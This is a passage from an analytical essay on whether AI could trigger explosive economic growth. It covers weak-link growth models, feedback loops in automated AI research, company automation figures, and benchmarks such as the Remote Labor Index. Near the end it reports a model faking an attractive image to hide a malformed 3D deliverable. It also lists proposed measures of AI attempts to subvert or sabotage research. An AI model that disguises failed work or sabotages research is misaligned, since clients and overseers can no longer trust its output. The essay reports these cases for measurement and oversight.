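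With an elasticity above one, the effect reverses. In Nordhaus's example, computers start at 2% of spending. If computing improves by 10% a year relative to everything else and the elasticity is 1.25, its share reaches about 2.6% after a decade, and total growth rises by only 0.06 percentage points. Even if information eventually made up all spending, growth would level off at 10% a year. Consumers' choices can therefore slow growth, but they cannot produce the third case above, in which machines help make more machines.

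A collapse in the price of one product is therefore weak evidence of a coming boom. The evidence would be stronger if people also spent a rising share of their income on that product.

### Weak links

The same logic applies inside production, because a firm can't finish a product by doing only half the tasks, however well it does them. Economists like the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Michael Kremer built a model of economic development around this example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how Charles Jones of Stanford applies the idea to AI. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year.

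Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a draft from March. In the model, producing anything requires many tasks. A machine can fully replace a person at a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. But one task is a poor substitute for another, so extra accounting does not make up for missing deliveries. A weak link is an unautomated task that limits the output of everything that depends on it.

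Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Because firms can also move tasks from people to machines, capital and labour as a whole substitute more easily than individual tasks do. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are therefore upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, and the estimates they rely on range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment, which rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now widespread.

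Suppose machines start doing some tasks for free and in unlimited quantities, and that these tasks account for a share *s* of all costs today. If *m* is the factor by which the output of those tasks rises, total output changes by a factor of

((1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

With σ below one, the exponent on *m* is negative, so the second term vanishes as *m* goes to infinity. What remains is

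(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of one half, the outer exponent is one and output simply rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output if elasticity is 0.3 | Output if it is 0.5 | Output if it is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

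(Output today = 1.)

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work accounts for one third of costs. With their elasticity of 0.3, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's summer 2026 article in which the share is half of all inputs and the gain is 19%. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2.

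These estimates are probably too low, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Office workers whom machines replaced would look for other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already doing them, the same production function with an elasticity of 0.3 would give a gain of about 48%. Retraining lawyers as electricians would take years, so the actual gain in the first decade is likely to lie between the two estimates.

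### Why half is a weak milestone

In the column for an elasticity of one half, making the first 50% of costs free doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Spread over ten years, the doubling would add about 7% a year to growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, the same automation would add only 3% a year. Automating half of all work would therefore be an enormous social change but still fall well short of explosive growth, which depends on automating the last few per cent.

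Historical data offer some support for this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. By that measure, the economy passed the halfway mark about fifty years ago, and growth did not accelerate. They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Improving existing machines, such as tractors, would not have helped for long, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

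For their estimates, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". The results are sensitive to the tool's estimates. In the baseline, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If automation was only half as fast as the tool estimated, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

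Any milestone of this kind must also specify whether it is a share of tasks or of costs. The 81% is a share of listed tasks, while *s* in the formula is a share of costs. Weighting tasks by cost is better for predicting output, provided the costs come from a fixed year, as in Davidson's measure.

### How slowly an explosion could start

To study the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation helps people find new ideas, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model with three assumptions about the hardest tasks. In one, people must always do about 3% of the tasks. In another, machines take over every task by a definite date. In the middle version, which they treat as the baseline, the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it.

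If machines keep improving as they have across private business, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% above its old trend. Growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task, and eventually falls to 0.5% a year if people always have to do some tasks. But the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

In a second set of runs, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must stay human. As with von Neumann's singularity, the infinity means the model has broken down. These runs begin with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the dates deserve less weight than the shape of the curve. The projections also keep changing, and in Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the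 faster runs reach growth of 13%.

The speed depends on the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It has been about 1.7% in private business and about 4% in the computer industry. When the capital share is steady, long-run growth in output per person is roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × the automation rate

The 0.5% is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ) when the elasticity σ is 0.3. The second term arises because the same workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. If people do 10% of the tasks and machines then automate half of those, twice as many workers are available for each remaining task.

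This formula implies a different threshold from the 80% capital share. Growth of 20% in output per person would require an automation rate of about 14%, eight times the historical rate. At that pace, the number of tasks that still need people would halve every five years.

In the baseline version, whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other. It is roughly the sum above divided by the economy's initial growth rate of 3%. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and levels off, though perhaps at a very high rate, if it is below one. They get 0.95 for private business, which implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, and 2.06 for computers. An automation rate of 1.7% puts Φ just under one and 1.8% puts it just over, so the data cannot show whether the economy's Φ is above or below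 one.

### Objections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. Many AI researchers and executives expect AI to have a large effect on growth within decades or even years, while economists who take bottlenecks seriously expect the effect to stay small for a long time.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario. He argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering much once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. The important date is then when robots can do general work as well as a typical person, which he puts at around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom among the tasks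 that seem likely to stay human for several decades, but Bayesian Investor expects machines to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of those tasks growth requires.

He is right that the disagreement is mostly about automation, since the model predicts explosive growth once machines can do everything. His evidence for the date is weaker. He relies on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tests and claims that the pattern will carry over to physical work, but the hardest physical tasks may be among the last few per cent of tasks to be automated.

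Other inputs could also become weak links. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Responding to a similar objection, Nordhaus argues that technology can cut the resources needed for each unit of output as fast as output grows. His example is computation, where the energy needed for one operation has fallen roughly ten-trillion-fold since the 1940s. Computation is an especially favourable example, since nobody expects similar reductions in the energy used to make bread or the steel used to build bridges.

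In Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson called Nordhaus's model a good standard for future work but far from the only possible one. Growth in that model accelerates while the rate of innovation stays constant, so the model leaves out the intelligence explosion that Good described. If AI made research faster, and the new ideas also made human work more productive, growth could speed up without easy substitution between capital and labour. Nordhaus discusses models in which knowledge produces knowledge ever faster, but notes that economists have not taken unbounded growth from this source seriously, partly because productivity growth has not accelerated and partly because the models assume that ideas do not get harder to find. We can therefore infer little about a singularity driven by research from evidence against Nordhaus's own mechanism.

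Another objection is that people keep inventing new work. In a model that Nordhaus attributes to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, automation takes over existing tasks while innovation creates new ones. Machines might master every task of 2016 after decades of effort, but by then innovation would have added more complex tasks, at which people have the advantage. If the two processes keep pace with each other, growth stays steady and people keep their place in production. The Redwood researcher who had to remind his AI agents to keep going was doing a new task of this kind, which hardly existed a few years earlier.

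Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines could take over the work of automation and might then automate new tasks faster than anyone could invent them. He admits that this is highly speculative, and it gives no reason to think that automation will outpace the creation of new tasks before such machines exist. His argument is still a reason to track how long people keep a newly created task before machines take it over. If that period shrank from decades to months, new tasks would offer workers little protection.

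If every task is essential, adding tasks can lower output, which is an odd way to model innovation. Jones and Tonetti therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat innovations as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. On this view, a new occupation delays the singularity only if people remain the cheapest way to do the old task behind it.

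### Shared and disputed conditions

In these models, people must stop being a bottleneck in almost all work, including work that has little to do with computing. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually slows again if even a few per cent of tasks are never automated. In Nordhaus's, an elasticity that stays below one has the same effect. Jones writes more generally, in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". Both models also require people to keep investing part of the extra output in machines that keep improving, and both assume that no other input, such as land or energy, becomes the new bottleneck.

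Growth models disagree about whether the capital share must rise before a singularity. In Nordhaus's model it must rise toward 100%, so 80% is a milestone. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline it stays near 36% even when growth explodes, because two forces offset each other. Automating new tasks raises the capital share, while improving the machines on old tasks lowers it by making their output cheap. A rising capital share would still be evidence for an approaching singularity, but a flat one would not rule it out.

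The models also differ on whether machines must be able to produce some output without people. An elasticity above one means that they can, whereas in the baseline of the weak-links model people always do at least one essential task. Automated research drives the acceleration in the weak-links model, but in Nordhaus's model machines improve at a constant 10% a year whoever does the research.

The last disagreement is about how much warning there would be. Nordhaus expects the shift of income from workers to capital to "flash warning signals" long before it is complete. In Jones and Tonetti's slower runs, an economy heading for an explosion and one heading for stagnation grow at almost the same rate for 75 years. To tell them apart, observers would have to look at which tasks still needed people and how fast the number of those tasks was falling.

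## Measuring the automation of AI research

AI research may be one of the first kinds of work to stop needing people, because nearly all of it happens on computers and the companies that do it also build the AI systems that could take it over. Many researchers therefore treat its automation as the first milestone toward a singularity. Cotra expects AI research to be automated before chipmaking or power plant operation reaches a comparable milestone, and Good's intelligence explosion begins with this automation. AI companies are openly aiming for it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that in 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought one was "a few years away".

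AI researchers choose ideas, design experiments (which mostly means writing code), run them and interpret the results. An AI system can take over a little or a lot of each of these stages. Most published figures measure only how much of this work AI has taken over, which is a separate question from how much faster AI improves as a result.

### When a research loop sustains itself

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists commonly use for this kind of feedback:

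rate of improvement of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* measures how good AI systems are, *k* is a constant, and *r* is the strength of the feedback. If *r* is one, doubling *A* doubles the speed at which it improves, so *A* grows by the same percentage every year. As *A* rises, that percentage falls if *r* is below one and keeps rising if *r* is above one.

Under this equation, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is one half and the first doubling takes two years, the next three take 2.8, 4 and 5.7 years, so AI keeps improving but the loop fades. Ord illustrates an accelerating loop with a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers, so every doubling of computer speed halves the time until the next, which corresponds to an *r* of two. If the first doubling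 takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

The value of *r* depends on two obstacles, which Charles Jones put into a growth model in 1995. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most one. Ideas also get harder to find, and a parameter β measures how quickly. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and

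*r* = 1 + λ − β

The loop therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so that the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the research. With λ at 0.8, the loop accelerates if β is 0.5 and fades if β is 1.1. Solomonoff's example assumes a λ of one and a β of zero, which means researchers never get in each other's way and ideas never get harder to find. But chip-makers have in fact needed more and more labour and money to keep computer speeds doubling.

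Ord thinks this equation makes infinite growth look too easy because it treats the feedback as continuous. In reality, an AI system helps to design a successor, a company trains it, and only then can the successor help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, so *A* stays finite however much each cycle adds. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, progress would speed up for three and a half years and then settle at sixteenfold growth a year. That isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it would still be alarming. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would squeeze a decade of progress into each year.

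Generation times differ between loops. Replacing the machines that print today's chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects such quick loops to run out of improvements soon unless something else about the model changes.

The feedback loop can extend beyond AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in others, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. For example, if a 1% improvement in AI software raised the rate of discovery in software by 0.6%, and the same held for chips, each field would slow down on its own. If a 1% improvement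 in either field also raised the rate of discovery in the other by 0.5%, improving both by 1% would raise both rates by 1.1%, and both fields would accelerate.

In one simulation based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough. But the simulation assumes that software research is completely automated, and how close AI companies are to that has to be measured.

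### What the companies report

Anthropic published the most detailed figure in September 2026, in what it calls a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research institute Epoch AI developed. At level 0, a task involves no AI. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

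By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level at which AI collaborates, and none had reached level 5. Anthropic rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. The company cautions that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-made work is risky, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

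A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking even if the ratings are generous, provided that they were equally generous in both months. Its implications for the pace of research are less clear, because AI's share can rise without people handing over any work. Suppose a laboratory's staff complete 100 tasks a week, and agents make it easy to add 35 extra checks and minor experiments. AI then leads 26% of all tasks, even though the staff do the same work as before and the new tasks may be worth little. This effect could be large at Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company released the index with three other measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development. These give useful context, but a direct estimate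 of how much faster research now goes would be more useful.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours. The agent might have failed many of these tasks alone, so the claim is weak evidence about Cotra's adequacy, which requires that research continue without people.

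Companies also publish figures about code. Chan and colleagues cite one from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates half of Google's new code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several more, including a roughly eightfold rise between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 in the lines of code that an Anthropic engineer adds to the company's software each day. Staff give lower figures when asked how much more productive AI makes them. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times. The surveys cover different people and dates, so the exact gaps between the figures mean little. But lines of code measure volume, and an engineer with an AI assistant may write a lot of code that she would previously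 have decided wasn't worth writing.

### Time horizons and independent tests

METR's time horizon was for a while the best outside evidence. The main version uses software and research tasks and a 50% success rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts its doubling time at four to seven months. Stricter versions require an 80% success rate and give much shorter horizons. The best model's horizon at 80% was 1 hour and 10 minutes when Chan and colleagues wrote their March 2026 paper.

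The measurement no longer works for the strongest systems. The tasks take humans up to 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. To estimate a system's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. When a system solves nearly all of them, its horizon lies beyond the longest task, and the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve that METR fits to the data. The difference between an estimate of 20 hours and one of 60 may then be due to little more than luck on a few tasks.

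New, longer tasks would help with this, though they are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. They would not solve a second problem that Ord raises. The time horizon behaves like an engineer's mean time between failures, which can rise sharply when reliability improves slightly. A system with a 99% chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake has a 50% horizon of 69 hours. At 99.9% an hour, the horizon is 693 hours. Perfect reliability would make the horizon infinite on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still learn slowly or lack original ideas. A rapidly growing horizon is good evidence that AI can finish longer routine projects and weaker evidence that it can take over choosing the projects.

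Tests of research itself point to the same gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two case studies are too few to establish a success rate, and the judges were comparing the agents' work with their own. But the judges knew the questions well, and the agents failed after the engineering stage, which is the part of the work that code-writing figures measure.

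Other results are more mixed. In the system cards that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, models generally beat people on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours. But the models had low success rates on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment on research taste in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, but it is part of research judgement, which involves several skills. AI may have some of these skills and lack others.

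A better test would compare people working alone, AI systems working alone and teams of both on the same research tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend such trials. If AI alone matched the teams over months of work, it would be hard to deny that AI could do the research adequately on its own. The trials are expensive because they require skilled researchers. Human participants also vary more from year to year than software does.

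### How much can be automated without a change of pace

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI. A doubling would mean two years' worth of progress every year. Growth models suggest that this finding could easily be compatible with the 26% that Claude leads.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Charles Jones of the weak-links model, names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field of research. They are the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli applies a similar idea to AI research and gives a formula for the most that automation can achieve. If AI can do a share α of the research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is σ, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research output by no more than a factor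 of

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

The other limit is the supply of AI labour. A company has a fixed number of chips at any moment, so as AI becomes able to do more kinds of task, the company has to spread those chips over more work. If AI labour is measured in units of the company's human research staff, a value of one means the chips can do as much work as all the people. In Tadepalli's model, total output can't exceed the sum of human and AI labour, whatever share of tasks AI can do. The table uses his formulas and his elasticity of 0.61.

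| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour is a tenth of human labour | AI labour equals human labour | AI labour is ten times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11 | 367 |

(Research output with people alone = 1.)

With AI labour at a tenth of human labour, an AI system that can do 90% of the tasks adds no more than one that can do 26%. If AI can do 26% of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour adds little more than the equivalent of a second research staff. These figures are for research output, and the pace of progress rises by less because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is one half, multiplying research output by 2.2 speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5. Claude's 26% is also not quite the same quantity as Tadepalli's α, because a person still supervises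 the work that Claude leads. Given these numbers, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress would be surprising.

The need for experiments also limits how much automation can speed up research, and Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other preliminary training, and the rest on final training runs, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers became free and unlimited but the chips for experiments did not, the weak-link formula in the previous section, with an elasticity of one half, would give a 50% increase in research output. The increase could be much larger if clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. A study of how easily researchers and experimental computing power can replace each other was inconclusive.

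A sudden speed-up could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. One example they give is kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels currently reach 50% of the physically possible efficiency, no AI system can more than double it. A laboratory could therefore report a year of record gains from better kernels just before those gains ran out.

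A doubled pace of AI research and a self-sustaining feedback loop are different milestones. AI could double the pace once, as a faster programming tool might, while the feedback remained too weak to keep accelerating progress. The feedback could also become strong enough before the pace has had time to double. The doubling is easier to explain and to define in advance, but it is hard to attribute to AI. The total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more chips would speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

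### Estimates of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly. They ask when progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.
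- The second quantity is how much a more capable AI system adds to research effort.
- The third is how much an improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds to the capability of AI systems.

They set the return to research at one, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must increase effort by about 15%.

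Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and people and chips from outside the loop have to supply the rest. The product of the three quantities is about 0.6. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but appears to be strengthening and could become strong enough soon.

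This is the most useful estimate so far, mainly because anyone can see what would change it, but it is fragile. Estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending partly on whether they cover only the main stage of training or all of it. If the true figure were tenfold and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the current 9% would already exceed it. However, research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean that each unit of effort produces less progress. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use accounted for a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, the threshold would rise to about 20%. The 9% is also uncertain because it comes from people's impressions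 of their own productivity, which are not very reliable.

The calculation also covers only the feedback loop inside AI research. Better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, and in the model this economic feedback adds to the 0.6. It would need to add about 0.4 to bring the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of the calibration partly because it works more slowly, although it may not be slow for a single company with eager investors.

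Tadepalli's paper, which appeared on 27 October, took a different approach and reached a less definite answer. In his model, a loop requires improvements in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research each chip does on those tasks. Improving capability alone spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, while improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that people still do. Capability and efficiency must each at least double whenever cumulative research effort doubles, where doubling capability means doubling the ceiling on research output from the formula above.

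Tadepalli estimates that doubling research effort brings 3.45 doublings in capability and 1.07 in efficiency. Both estimates exceed one, but their uncertainty ranges extend well below it. When he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws led to self-sustaining acceleration. This happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

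The 49% isn't a forecast that an explosion has even odds, because it leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, and its capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons and on an assumption about how common very long tasks are. "Not yet" and "about even" don't contradict each other, because Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while Tadepalli asks where past trends would eventually lead. The conclusion I find most persuasive from the two papers together is that efficiency progress matters most to the answer and is also the factor on which the available estimates disagree most.

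Ord cautions that any such estimate covers only the progress AI has already made, whereas whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback over the whole course of improvement. A value above one this year is evidence for an explosion, but it could fall next year, and a value below one could rise. He suggests also tracking how the value changes and how much further companies can shorten the generation time.

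Even a self-sustaining loop might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Computers can quickly check new algorithms and mathematical proofs, so progress could accelerate in algorithms, mathematics and much of programming while AI improved only gradually at work whose quality is hard to score.

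### Which figures outsiders can check

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, partly because benchmark scores say so little about what happens inside companies. They fall into four groups:

- Five come from experiments: scores on AI research tasks, the comparisons of people, AI and teams, the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score, tests for misbehaviour by AI systems, and drills that show whether a company would catch an AI system told to sabotage its research.
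- Two come from surveys, which ask staff how much AI helps them and how far it shapes major decisions, such as which model to train.
- Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how often AI-made work turns out to have defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert research.
- Four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, how the company divides its computing power, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

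Several of these measures are about oversight, because a company could automate research faster than its staff can review the results. The record of researchers' time looks especially useful for tracking the pace of automation. It would show a shift from writing code to checking AI's work long before anyone lost a job.

The share of research spending that goes to computing is a small-scale version of Nordhaus's capital share. A rise might mean that machines are replacing researchers or that experiments have become bigger. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on computing has a share of 67%. If it doubles its computing budget to run larger experiments, the share rises to 80% even if machines take over no tasks from researchers. Headcount, meanwhile, can rise even as machines do more of the work. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between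 2023 and 2025, which shows that people were still worth hiring but not how much of the work they did themselves.

| Published figure | Source | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research | Anthropic's internal records | Nothing, unless Anthropic lets auditors repeat the ratings |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's own measurements | How its released models do on similar tasks |
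| AI generates half of new code | Google | Nothing directly |
| No sustained doubling of pace | Anthropic | Whether benchmark trends have sped up, but not why |
| Time horizons | METR | The trend up to about 16 hours |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Independent researchers | Older models; training data since 2024 are scarce |
| Staff numbers and use of computing power | Outside estimates | Rough totals from public sources |

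Most of the figures that outsiders can check best do not determine whether the loop sustains itself. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than all his other inputs combined. To calculate that rate for recent models, researchers would need to know how much computing power was used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the data that companies could feasibly publish, along with the division of research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and the share of technical advances that AI produced.

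Companies may refuse to disclose such numbers, since a rival could learn a lot from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. A total would hide a single company that had pulled ahead, which is what a government would most want to know. Officials would therefore have to look at each company's reports separately.

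## Measuring the automation of ordinary work

Evidence about automation is easier to get outside AI companies. Statistical offices survey employers, researchers study payroll records, and freelance platforms know what clients will pay people to do. But a claim such as "AI has automated half of all work" could refer to any of four quantities:

- Capability is the share of tasks that AI could do well enough for someone to pay for the result.
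- Use is the share of tasks for which people use AI, however small its part in them.
- Unattended work is the share of tasks that AI completes with nobody directing or checking it.
- Job loss is the fall in the number of people whom employers pay to do the work.

### Four answers for one occupation

Software development shows how much these can differ. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting.

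By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, so measured by use, AI had automated nearly all of the coding. People still reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, so at most 32% were merged without a second person looking at them. Even that figure overstates unattended work, because the study excluded changes submitted by bots, so a developer had submitted every change in the data. There was no job loss. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while pull requests per active developer grew 2.09-fold, which implies that the number of developers contributing code rose by about half.

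Capability is the hardest of the four to infer from these data. Pull requests leave out design, meetings and mentoring, which are also part of a developer's job. AI also seems to have been much less useful in older code. Developers who adopted it produced about 44% more in projects started since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. The contributors may have checked the code carefully themselves or hardly read it, so the lack of outside review doesn't prove that nobody was involved.

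### Tests on paid remote work

The most direct test of capability is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on the platform Upwork, such as floor plans, product animations and data analysis, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

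When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 6.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.3% and its Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that this score covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test.

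Some of the increase comes from giving the agents more resources. The first agents had an hour per project and a budget of $30. Newer ones had up to 24 hours, $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But more time can't explain the whole increase. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

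A passing grade also doesn't mean that the agent is worth hiring. If every attempt by Fable 5 used its full $150, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. Actual spending was lower, since most attempts stayed under the limit. But the client would also have to pay someone to check which attempts had succeeded, and that is hard to automate. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety built and calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human reviewers' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could only discover this by opening the malformed 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. As long as people have to check results this way, the work agents do unattended will lag well behind what they are capable of.

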